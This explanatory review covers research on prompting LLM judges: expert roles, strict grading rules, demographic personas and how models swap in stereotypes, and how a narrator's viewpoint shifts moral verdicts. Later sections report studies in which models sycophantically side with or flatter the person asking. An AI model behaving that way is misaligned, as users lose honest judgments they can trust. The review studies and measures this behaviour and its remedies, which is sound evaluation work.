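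An early test found small gains from suitable roles. In *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation*, Stahl, Biermann and colleagues (2024) had Mistral 7B score school essays that two people had also scored.

| Role | Weighted kappa with human scores |
|---|---|
| None | 0.480 |
| Teacher's assistant | 0.508 |
| Educational researcher | 0.509 |
| Creative writing mentor | 0.477 |

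The gain of about 0.03 could come from the role or from other changes in wording. For example, the prompt for the researcher role also changed the heading "Task" to "Analysis Task". Paraphrasing a single prompt changed kappa by much more than 0.03 in the test by Thomas and colleagues, where adding a role slightly lowered agreement on average. Stahl and colleagues would need to test several wordings of each role to show that the role itself mattered.

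Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, isolated the effect of the role better. They took an existing prompt for judging search results and added only "You are acting as" and a role. The roles included a professional search quality rater and an expert in the subject of the query, such as a sociology professor for a question about school testing. The table shows the average change in weighted kappa with human judgments on two sets of queries, one with mostly short factual questions and one with longer, more open ones.

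| Judge | Professional rater, short queries | Professional rater, long queries | Subject expert, short queries | Subject expert, long queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.074 | −0.090 | −0.045 | −0.072 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.013 | +0.005 | −0.012 | +0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.051 | −0.011 | +0.011 | +0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.148 | −0.079 | −0.136 | −0.048 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.024 | −0.003 | +0.018 | 0.000 |
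| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.015 | −0.021 | +0.019 | −0.008 |

The professional rater role lowered agreement with human judgments in nine of the twelve cases, and any gains were tiny. Every role tested made GPT-4o agree less with human judgments. Roles mostly made the models slightly stricter or more lenient rather than reversing their verdicts, so GPT-4o still ranked whole search systems much as people did.

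Expertise doesn't seem to explain the few gains. Mohtadi and colleagues also tried roles with deliberately irrelevant skills, such as a purchasing specialist for the question about school testing. On the short queries, these roles produced Qwen2.5 72B's largest gain in agreement, 0.039, while a similar description of a relevant expert raised it by 0.010. The same kind of irrelevant role lowered Qwen2.5 7B's agreement by 0.193. The judges read summaries of about 80 tokens instead of full documents, and the models are fairly old, so the exact numbers may not apply to current judges.

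Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) found a more favorable result for roles in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*. They tested nine prompting strategies with four open judges on translations and news summaries. Roles written for the specific task and language had the highest average correlation with human ratings, 0.483. Roles could still have lowered the correlation for some judges, and the strategies' effects on scores often reversed from one judge to another. Across more than a million scores, mostly for texts written by people, the choice of strategy explained 1.2% of the variation. The combination of strategy and judge explained another 5.6%, so a developer can't assume that the best strategy on average will suit a particular judge.

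### "You are a harsh teaching assistant"

Some role instructions also include rules, which can have much larger effects than the role. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had models grade a programming exam taken by 570 students. Two people had graded every exam, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35.

The standard prompt told the model, "You are a strict but fair teaching assistant." An alternative called it a "HARSH teaching assistant" and told it to give incomplete or faulty work the lowest defensible score and never to give partial credit if a task didn't run correctly. With this prompt, 14 of 17 open models became unusable by the researchers' standard, with average errors of at least 8 points. Three of them gave nearly every student a zero.

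Habibullah and colleagues then tested the sentences separately on three models. Calling the model harsh, without the rules, changed the average error by less than two points. Adding both rules brought the average error to between 20 and 26 points. One model, Mistral Small 24B, still gave almost everyone a zero when the researchers kept the rules but changed "harsh" to "fair". The ban on partial credit contradicted the rubric, which awarded points for parts of a task. The researchers checked two sets of grades by hand and found that 20% of the zeros in one set and 43% in the other came with an explanation that listed partial credit.

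Stronger commercial models handled the conflict better. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17.

On a second exam, the same harsh prompt made seven of the 17 open models more accurate. Most models had given too many points on that exam under the standard prompt, and the harsh prompt partly corrected this. GPT-5.4 had been marking the first exam too low, and a lenient role reduced its average error on that exam from 4.69 to 2.69 points. On the second exam, however, the lenient role increased its average error from 4.30 to 8.30 points.

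A role that raises or lowers standards will therefore bring a judge's scores closer to people's if it happens to offset the judge's existing bias, but the same role can make agreement worse on another set of items. A developer who tests the role on only one exam could easily mistake this offset for better judgment. If human graders do withhold partial credit, a clear rule in the rubric is safer than a role, because the developer can check the rule against the other criteria.

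The standard prompt also had a role, so the study compares two kinds of teaching assistant and can't show what having a role adds. There is even less evidence for the most common line, "You are an impartial judge". In Yagubyan's test, one prompt used this line and the other asked for a "fair and unbiased evaluator", but the prompts also differed in other ways, and the study didn't compare the verdicts with human ratings. None of these studies tested judges with and without the "impartial judge" line on items that people had rated.

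### Where to put the role

Developers often put the role in the system message, the part of the prompt for standing instructions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* does this with "Please act as an impartial judge". The same message contains the criteria and an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers, while the question and answers are in the user's message. If this prompt works well, the role may contribute little, because the sentences after it are much more specific.

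Hu and colleagues compared roles in the system message with roles in the user's message. Placement made little difference in Qwen and Mixtral. In Llama, whose training puts more weight on system messages, roles helped more and did less damage when they were in the system message.

A role in the system message may also replace a default message the model would otherwise receive. Leaving the system message empty, with no role anywhere, lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy from 68.4% to 64.0%, but made almost no difference in Qwen2.5 7B (71.7% and 71.3%). Some of the apparent effect of a role could therefore come from losing the default message. A developer can separate the two effects by running the judge on the same human-rated items with the default message, an empty message and the role.

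## Can a persona make a model judge as a particular group would?

A persona describes who somebody is, such as "You are a Black woman aged 35 to 39" or "You are a Republican with a college degree". Developers use personas to get the judgment that such a person would give, whereas they use expert roles to get a more competent judgment.

The aim makes sense because some of the disagreement about offence, politics and morals follows group lines. An average over all raters gives the most weight to the groups with the most raters, so a developer who wants a model to judge offensive comments as humans would has to decide whose ratings it should match, such as those of the site's users, the people the comments are about, or the public as a whole. A persona might let one model stand in for whichever group the developer chooses.

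### Simulated respondents

The idea comes from survey research. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real participants in American election surveys and asked how each person would vote. The online review *AI-generated survey data* reports correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between the model's answers and the participants' real votes in three elections. These votes were unusually easy to predict because the descriptions included each person's party.

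In the same year, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion polls. The answers were closer to the views of some demographic groups than others, according to the summary by Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. A model therefore leans towards some groups even without a persona, and adding one might correct that lean or introduce a new error.

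### Matching the average and matching the spread

Suppose 100 members of a group rate how offensive a comment is, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). A developer collects 100 ratings from a model under each of two personas. All the numbers are invented.

| Rating | Group | Persona A | Persona B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 25 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 35 |
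| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Persona A has exactly the right average, but it doesn't show that 30 people found the comment very offensive and 30 saw nothing wrong with it. Persona B does show this disagreement, though its average is slightly too high.

Researchers often measure this with the earth mover's distance, the smallest number of steps per rating needed to turn one set of ratings into the other. For persona B, moving five ratings from 5 to 1 takes 20 steps, or 0.2 per rating. For persona A the distance is 1.4. The largest possible distance on this scale is 4, so a similarity score can be defined as

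similarity = 1 − distance / 4

which gives 0.65 for persona A and 0.95 for persona B. A developer who only wants to rank comments from mild to severe may need just the averages. One who wants to hide any comment that a quarter of the group finds very offensive needs the spread.

Checking a persona against single answers can favor one whose answers vary less than people's do, because a judge that always gives the most common answer agrees with people more often than they agree with one another. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, argue for comparing whole distributions of answers because a person's recorded answer is only one of several they might have given.

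### Does naming a group bring the judge closer to it?

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) used the similarity score to test this. They took 7,210 English texts that 971 people had rated on five-point scales. Emails were rated for politeness, tweets for intimacy and Reddit comments for offensiveness. The raters had also reported their gender, age, race and education. For each text, 23 open models gave a probability to each of the five ratings, once without a persona and once with each matching persona. The researchers then compared both sets of probabilities with the ratings from the group that the persona described.

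Without a persona, most models' judgments were closer to those of White raters than to those of Black raters. The average gap in similarity was 0.047 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.089 for the versions without that training. Across the three tasks combined, every model's judgments were closest to those of raters with a college degree. The models matched men and women about equally well.

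Adding a persona helped 10 of the 11 raw models. Among the 12 instruction-trained models, the kind developers use as judges, it helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged. The average effect was close to zero, but it differed by group. Similarity rose slightly for White raters and men, and fell for Black raters, Asian raters and women. The drops were largest for ratings of offensiveness, where telling a model that it was Black lowered its similarity to Black raters by 0.074, equivalent to moving 30% of its ratings one step further from theirs. The persona of a Black woman lowered similarity by 0.087, the largest effect in the study.

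For each group, the table shows how its actual average rating differed from the overall human average and how far the persona moved the instruction-trained judges' ratings. The researchers rescaled ratings to run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale is 0.25.

| Persona | Offensiveness, real difference | Offensiveness, shift in judge | Politeness, real difference | Politeness, shift in judge |
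|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |

On offensiveness, the Black and White personas moved the models' ratings in the right direction but too far. Women's ratings hardly differed from the average, but the female persona made the models noticeably more sensitive. The models seem to have applied a stereotype that women take offence more easily.

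Whether a persona helped depended largely on how the judge's ratings compared with people's before the persona was added. On politeness, the judges' average rating without a persona was 0.38, compared with 0.58 for people, so almost any persona that raised their ratings brought them closer to people's. On offensiveness, raising the ratings moved them further from people's. The "harsh" and lenient teaching assistants in the grading study showed the same pattern. A persona can therefore improve agreement with a group without giving the model any information about how that group judges.

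Each text had only about six ratings, so a group's reference for one text often comes from one or two people. Occhipinti and colleagues checked their group comparisons with two methods that are less affected by small numbers of raters. One tested whether the judge's most probable rating matched the group's most common one. The models had 4 to 70 billion parameters and gave their ratings without reasoning first. Larger models matched people better overall, but size was unrelated to how much a persona helped. Current commercial judges might respond differently.

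### Labels, surnames and interviews

A developer can introduce the same persona in several ways. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed 47 papers and found nine common types of persona prompt. Some address the model directly ("You are..."), while others describe a third person ("Think of...") or present a short interview in which the persona states its identity. The prompt conveys that identity with a phrase such as "a Hispanic woman", with categories ("a person of gender 'female'") or with a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia".

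Five open models wrote self-descriptions for 15 combinations of race and gender. When the prompt named the group directly, the descriptions often contained clichés. Those of Black personas frequently mentioned "resilience" and "strength", and those of other non-White personas focused on "heritage". When an English prompt told Gemma 3 27B to think of a Hispanic person, 69.5% of its self-descriptions were mainly in another language, but none were when the prompt used a surname or the interview format. Surnames and interviews also reduced clichés in all five models, but some surnames common among Black Americans led models to describe people living in France.

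The same models answered 100 opinion-poll questions as members of eight groups. For the best model, OLMo 2 7B, the average distance from the real group's answers was 0.14 with a direct label and 0.12 with an interview. Random answers had an average distance of 0.25. The wording made less difference here than in the self-descriptions.

Occhipinti and colleagues also tried an interview format, which gave worse results. Similarity fell for all 16 groups in the instruction-trained models, and the loss for Black raters grew from 0.027 to 0.035. This doesn't strictly conflict with the results of Lutz and colleagues, who compared personas with one another and with random answers, but not with a prompt without a persona. An interview could be the best way to introduce a persona and still give worse results than using no persona. The tasks also differed, and the attitudes measured in an opinion poll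 are more closely tied to identity than judgments of an email's politeness are.

### What demographic traits can predict

Even a model with perfect knowledge of each group would predict individuals' ratings poorly. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Hu and Collier in which traits such as gender, age and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's ratings on most subjective tasks. If they explain 10%, the best possible prediction from those traits has a correlation of about 0.32 (√0.10) with individual ratings. Two women of the same age and education may disagree about a comment because of their experiences, values or sense of humor, which the persona doesn't include.

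Chen and colleagues compared four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar traits. In a large survey of American social attitudes, the table predicted 58.9% of individual answers, and the best model only matched it. In a large survey of values in 63 countries, the table predicted 38.8% of answers and the models predicted between 17.0% and 27.7%.

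The models also treated traits as far more decisive than they are. To measure this, Chen and colleagues calculated

share explained = variation between group averages / total variation

Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. For attitudes to gender roles, they explained about 10% of the variation among real people and 60% to 69% in the simulated answers.

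A high share may mean that the simulated groups are too far apart, too uniform, or both. Suppose two equally large groups have average answers of 2.8 and 3.2, and the variance within each group is 1. The variance between the groups is 0.04, so group membership explains 0.04 / 1.04, or about 4%, of the total variance. If a model gets both averages right but reduces the variance within each group to 0.04, the share rises to 50%.

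Small samples also raise the share of variation that political group appears to explain. Each question had only about 100 simulated respondents. If 100 random answers were divided among seven political groups, group membership would explain about 6% of the variation by chance. This could account for much of the smaller differences in the study, but not for a rise from 1.5% to 67%.

Simulated groups often lack variety in their answers. On the poll questions used by Lutz and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B assigned more than 99.9% of the probability to a single option in 88% of cases. It was good at finding the majority's answer, but its answers as a whole were further from people's than random answers would be.

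Newer models can make a group's answers too uniform or too varied. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict whether each of 340 Americans would agree that vaccines are safe. Of those people, 70% actually agreed, 26% were neutral and 4% disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, and its answers had about a quarter of the real variance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree, and its answers varied 1.64 times as much as people's did. All three models made larger errors for Republicans than for Democrats. Claude's average error was 1.62 points for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats.

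Rewording the prompt raised weighted kappa in 23 of 24 comparisons, but it also increased the squared errors in eight of these. Weighted kappa can rise when predictions become more spread out, even if they don't get closer to people's answers. A developer who tunes a persona on kappa alone could therefore choose one that predicts people's answers less accurately.

More information about each person can restore some variety in the simulated answers. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), simulated people varied more on all four attitude scales when each was based on a real person's other survey answers than when each was based on seven demographic traits. But this requires data about individuals, which developers who resort to personas often don't have.

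### Asking for an estimate instead

A developer can ask a model about a group instead of having it play a member. For example, the prompt "You are a woman. Is this comment toxic?" can become "What percentage of women would find this comment toxic?" If the model's estimate is 60%, it can give that number. With the role instruction, it has to answer "yes" or "no", and if it always picks the more likely answer, it will answer "yes" every time.

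Sampling many answers does not reliably solve this problem, because models are poor at matching their answers to the probabilities they can state. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models how often a biased coin lands on heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models gave to heads and tails were badly wrong. The models were much more accurate when asked to state the percentages.

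The same happened with real groups' opinions and book preferences. Meister and colleagues measured the share of answers that would have to change to match the group. For GPT-4, this error was 55.0% when they used its probabilities for the answer options, 27.8% when it wrote out 30 simulated answers, and 22.9% when it stated percentages. Giving every option an equal share would have produced an error of 36.3%. The small sample may explain some of the disadvantage of simulated answers, since even with perfect knowledge of the group, 30 answers would leave an error of 11.5%.

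Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, found that this advantage comes mostly from the spread of answers. They gave three open models personas from 66 countries and regions, and the models' stated percentages were closer to the real survey answers than their answer probabilities were. But the answer ranked most likely was about equally accurate with either method, and the two methods ranked different answers first on 35% to 40% of questions. A developer who checks a model's stated percentages may therefore learn little about how it will answer in the role.

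Stated percentages can also look accurate because they are fairly even. One model appeared to match opinion in Mongolia better than opinion in almost any other country, although it had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolians were close to evenly divided on many questions, so an uninformed guess that spread the percentages widely would also have scored well.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, make the strongest case for having a model estimate a group's judgments directly. They used 120 online comments, each rated as toxic or not by at least 50 members of the group. Models and other people then estimated what percentage of the group had called each comment toxic. A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. For women's ratings, the model's estimate was about as accurate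 as averaging the yes/no ratings of three to five women.

This is a more modest result than it may seem, because so few ratings give a rough average. If a share p of the group finds a comment toxic, the typical error of an average over k members is

√(p(1 − p) / k)

With p = 0.7 and k = 4, the standard error is √(0.21 / 4) ≈ 0.23, so an estimate as accurate as four ratings would typically be off by about 23 percentage points on such a comment. That is useful to a developer who would otherwise pay for one or two ratings per comment, but it can't replace a panel of 50.

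Reasoning sometimes made the estimates worse, especially estimates of non-binary people's ratings. In their written reasoning, the models shifted from estimating what the group would say to deciding whether the comment met a definition of toxicity, which may explain the worse estimates. A prompt could repeat that the answer should predict what the group would say, but Amin and colleagues didn't test whether this helps.

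Research has not yet fully compared role-playing a group with estimating its answers. Amin and colleagues compared estimates with human raters' answers but not with personas' answers. Two other teams, Meister and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, kept the persona and changed how the model expressed its answer. Chen and colleagues also asked for percentages, which brought the overall spread of answers much closer to people's but didn't consistently reduce the exaggerated differences between groups. Asking for an estimate seems to restore disagreement within a group more reliably than it removes stereotypes about the group.

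Estimates also become less accurate as the group becomes smaller or more specific. On a set of safety ratings, the model's errors were larger for Black raters than for White raters, and they grew as the researchers combined more traits. People were better than most models at estimating how non-binary people's ratings differed from men's. Developers often find these groups the hardest to recruit, but a developer who needs their view still has to collect enough ratings from them to measure the error in the estimates.

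## How do the storyteller's viewpoint and opinions change a verdict?

A persona defines the model's role as judge, but the text being judged often has a narrator too. When a user describes a quarrel and asks who was wrong, the model reads one side's account, often with hints about the answer that side would like. Ideally, the verdict would depend on what happened and not on how well the narrator tells it.

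### The same dilemma told differently

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested this with 2,939 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 altered versions of each post. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B gave 129,156 verdicts on these versions and also judged each original three times. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

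Three versions had surface edits, such as a changed detail about the weather. Two retold the whole story from a fixed point of view, and six added a sentence meant to shift the blame. Here is an invented dilemma with some of these changes.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | I took my sister's bike without asking because my bus didn't come. I brought it back an hour late, so she missed her class. I felt bad about it. Am I the asshole? |
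| First person, no Reddit wording | The same story, ending "Am I at fault?" |
| Third person | The main person took their sister's bike without asking because the bus didn't come. They brought it back an hour late, so the sister missed her class. The main person felt bad about it. Is the main person at fault? |
| Self-justifying | I took my sister's bike without asking because my bus didn't come. I brought it back an hour late, so she missed her class. I don't think I did anything wrong. Am I the asshole? |

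The events are the same in every row: the missing bus, the lack of permission, the late return and the missed class. The last version also drops the narrator's remorse, because Gemini had instructions to remove anything that contradicted the new sentence.

The next table shows how often a verdict differed from the model's most common verdict on the original post.

| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
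|---|---|
| Surface edit | 7.5% |
| Sentence meant to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| First person, no Reddit wording | 21.3% |
| Third person | 27.3% |

The two point-of-view versions together changed 24.3% of verdicts, from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen.

Surface edits probably had a small effect of their own, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute most of the verdict changes that followed them to random variation between runs. They base this on the three verdicts on each original post, which disagreed in 8.3% of cases. That rate overstates how often a single new run would differ from the usual verdict, because three runs have more chances to disagree. If a model gives an unusual verdict 3% of the time, three runs will disagree about 9% of the time.

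Much of the point-of-view effect may come from the forum's conventions or the labels. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person version kept the narrator's viewpoint. It removed the Reddit wording, and the judges chose from labels such as "At fault" instead of the forum's acronyms. Those changes alone flipped 21.3% of verdicts, and the third-person version flipped only six percentage points more. Researchers could isolate the viewpoint by comparing first-person and third-person versions that use the same labels and equally neutral language.

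The point-of-view versions turned more verdicts against the narrator than in the narrator's favor. The judges switched to blaming the narrator 1,852 times and to clearing them 1,254 times.

As with paraphrased instructions, verdicts on close cases changed most often. When a model's answers to a dilemma varied a lot between identical runs, it was roughly twice as likely to change its verdict as when they hardly varied. Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable.

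### Self-defense and friends' opinions

The sentences meant to shift blame changed only slightly more verdicts than surface edits did, but some of them consistently pushed verdicts in one direction. Adding that most people thought the narrator had overreacted raised the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, the largest shift. Having the narrator admit to similar behavior in the past also increased blame on the narrator. Saying that the other party had done this kind of thing before shifted the most blame to them.

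Self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea even though it made her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed no one. When Gemini replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three models blamed him, and Claude called him "paternalistic".

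Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defense as a reason for suspicion. But the models may instead be responding to the missing remorse. In one of their examples, the edit removed "I felt bad for blowing up", and a person might also judge someone more harshly without that sentence. Adding a self-justifying line while keeping the remorse would help separate the two explanations.

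### Changing the instructions instead of the story

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the posts fixed and changed the protocol, meaning the way the prompt asked for a verdict. The main protocol asked for a verdict and then an explanation. One alternative reversed that order, and another put the instructions in the system message. An unstructured protocol gave the model only the post, and GPT-4.1-mini then classified the reply.

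The table compares each alternative with the main protocol, using 100 unaltered posts and all four models.

| Protocol | Verdicts that differed from the main protocol |
|---|---|
| Explanation first | 22.8% |
| Instructions in the system message | 22.5% |
| Unstructured | 55.0% |

On a larger sample of 1,200 original and altered posts, structured protocols agreed 67.6% of the time (kappa 0.55). Only 35.7% of cases had the same verdict under "all three protocols", but this figure apparently covers the three alternatives, including the unstructured one. The three structured protocols gave matching verdicts in 59% to 68% of cases, depending on the model.

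Part of the 55.0% comes from the classification step. GPT-4.1-mini's labels matched those of two human raters on 47.5% and 55.9% of a set of unstructured replies, while the raters' labels matched each other on 67.8%. It also chose "no verdict" much more often than the raters did. Still, the judges clearly blamed narrators less often when not asked for a verdict. The share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and many replies offered support or practical advice instead.

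Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the protocol matters more than any change to the story. Their choice of posts biases the comparison toward that conclusion. They chose the 1,200 posts so that each of the four kinds of blame made up a quarter of GPT-4.1's original verdicts, whereas in the full collection more than half of the verdicts blamed only the other party, and those were the hardest to change. The system-message version also shortened the label definitions, so it changed more than the position of the instructions.

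Reasoning models were only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured protocols in 69.2% of cases with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did so in 61.3% of cases, compared with 58.6% for V3.

### Siding with the person who asks

Sycophancy can lead a judge to side with the person asking when the facts don't justify it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes several ways researchers have measured sycophancy, including agreement with false claims and support for a user's conduct in a conflict. Anthropic found sycophantic behavior in 25% of the conversations about relationships that it examined, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

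The storyteller's effect on a verdict is easiest to see when both sides of a quarrel ask a model about it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues in which models supported both conflicting accounts in nearly half of the Reddit cases, so at least one of the two answers in each of those cases must have depended on who was telling the story.

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether rephrasing the user's message reduces sycophancy. The researchers wrote 40 questions about debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements, some plain and some beginning "I believe" or "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, and two language models scored the replies from 0 to 15 for flattery,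 excessive agreement and three similar faults.

Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Replies to statements scored higher, especially when the user sounded certain or wrote in the first person. The researchers then tried three ways of reducing sycophancy in replies to statements. The table shows how each one changed the odds that a reply would score above any given level, compared with leaving the prompt alone. These figures are calculated from the study's statistical estimates. A treatment that lowers the estimate by d multiplies the odds by e^(−d).

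| Treatment | Estimate | Odds compared with no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Have the model restate the message as a question, then answer | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Have another model turn the message into a question first | −0.55 | 0.19 |

The last method probably works best because the user's opinion never reaches the model that answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary recommends that developers add a rephrasing instruction to the system message, and that users ask whether something is true instead of saying they believe it.

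Some of this improvement is almost automatic, because a model can't agree too readily with an opinion that isn't in the question. Dubois and colleagues measured the style of replies to questions without clear answers, so their test can't show whether the verdicts became more accurate or closer to people's. Most scores were already low, with a median of 1 out of 15.

Models are more likely to agree with a user who states a preference, even when the user then asks a question. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about personal decisions such as what to name a cat. The models agreed with "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time, averaged over both options. Adding "I've settled on Luna" before the question raised agreement by an average of 24 percentage points, and agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models.

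Asking "Luna is the better choice, right?" lowered agreement to 41%. Older models tended to agree more with this version than with the neutral question, while many newer ones agreed less. GPT-5.6-Luna's agreement fell by 28 points with "right?" but rose by 48 points with "I've settled on Luna". Newer models may have learned to resist this familiar way of seeking approval without becoming less sensitive to a stated preference. A developer who tests a judge only with "right?" could therefore miss most of its sycophancy.

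The way a user states an opinion also affects accuracy on factual questions. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open models with 21 ways of suggesting an answer. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most when the user wrote "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", with a drop of 0.29, to 0.28. But X is arguably the literal answer to that question, since the user has just said what "we" think. The next largest drop, 0.16, occurred when the user cited an unnamed expert. Whether users called themselves experts made almost no difference.

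The relationship that a prompt sets up can also affect a model's answers. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a model that agreed with users on contested topics 93% of the time when the prompt presented the exchange as a chat with a casual friend, 5% of the time with a neutral prompt, and 2% with an expert one.

### When is a shift an error?

Some details that a narrator adds should affect a model's verdict. For example, taking the sister's bike without asking looks less serious if she had lent it out freely for years. Adding that it was a sunny day should not affect the verdict.

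In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) propose judging a shift in a model's answer by the support the model had when it answered. By this standard, a model can be right to follow a reliable source even if the source turns out to be wrong. It can also be a mistake for the model to give in to an unsupported claim that happens to be true.

In one experiment, four recent models answered exam questions that came with a claim that a wrong answer was correct. The models followed the claim more often when it came from a credible source than when it came from the user. Telling them that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference to how often they followed the user's claim. This suggests that a tendency to please the user explains only part of sycophancy, and that models also give too much weight to claims in the prompt.

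In a comparison where half of the suggested answers were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% and 98% of the time, respectively. When Shapira and colleagues added system messages against sycophancy, the models became less likely to follow either the user or the credible source, so reducing sycophancy can make a model ignore good evidence.

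Training can have the same side effect. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep correct answers when a user merely insisted they were wrong. On a fact-checking dataset, the trained model gave in 32.9 points less often, but it also corrected its own mistakes 53.7 points less often when shown a reference note containing the evidence. A developer who adds an instruction against sycophancy should therefore test the judge with both unsupported opinions and good evidence.

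Moral questions are harder because people disagree about what counts as evidence. *BayesBench* (2026) does not count third parties' reactions in Reddit posts as moral evidence. Friends have often heard only the narrator's side, so their support may mean little, but if they still blame the narrator, their opinion is stronger evidence. The 4.3-point shift after friends' criticism may therefore be partly reasonable, though its ideal size is unclear.

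A change of viewpoint can also carry information. A first-person account comes from an interested party who may leave things out, while a neutral third-person account may read like established fact, so a judge could reasonably trust them to different degrees. A developer who wants a verdict on the stated facts alone can instruct the judge to treat them as true, then use a third-person rewrite as a check. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes prompts for this. One is for producing a rewrite that keeps every material fact and ends with "Did Person A act wrongly?", and another is for comparing the two verdicts while ignoring differences in sympathy or tone.

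### Do models shift where people do?

People's moral judgments also depend on context, so a human-aligned judge may need to shift when they do. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) compared people with language models on 302 dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule might do some good, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They changed one feature at a time, spelling out the benefit, describing the suffering vividly, or making the victim someone close, such as a family member.

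Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that strongly favored the rule in the original dilemmas moved about as much as the others. The benefit had the largest effect on most models. But in a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, willingness rose most for a close relationship (12.2 points), followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and the benefit (8.3).

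The table shows how often some of the models agreed with people on the original dilemmas and how well their shifts correlated with people's shifts.

| Model | Agreement on originals | Benefit | Suffering | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
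| OpenHermes 2.5 7B | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes, a small older model, agreed least with people on the original dilemmas but had the highest correlations for two of the three changes. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that a model that agrees with people on the original dilemmas doesn't necessarily agree with them about how context should change the verdict.

The survey is too small to rank the models. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be chance. The human shifts are noisy too, because each person saw only one version of each dilemma. If the 132 people were evenly divided among the four versions, each version had about 33 answers, and the standard error of a shift on one dilemma could be as large as

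√(0.25 / 33 + 0.25 / 33) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points, about the size of the average shifts. A larger survey might find closer agreement between models and people, or clearer differences.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that models judged an argument less likely to persuade a third party than to persuade themselves, whereas research on people has found the opposite. But when models answered from the observer's view, most features of the argument influenced their judgments in a way that was closer to how they influenced people.

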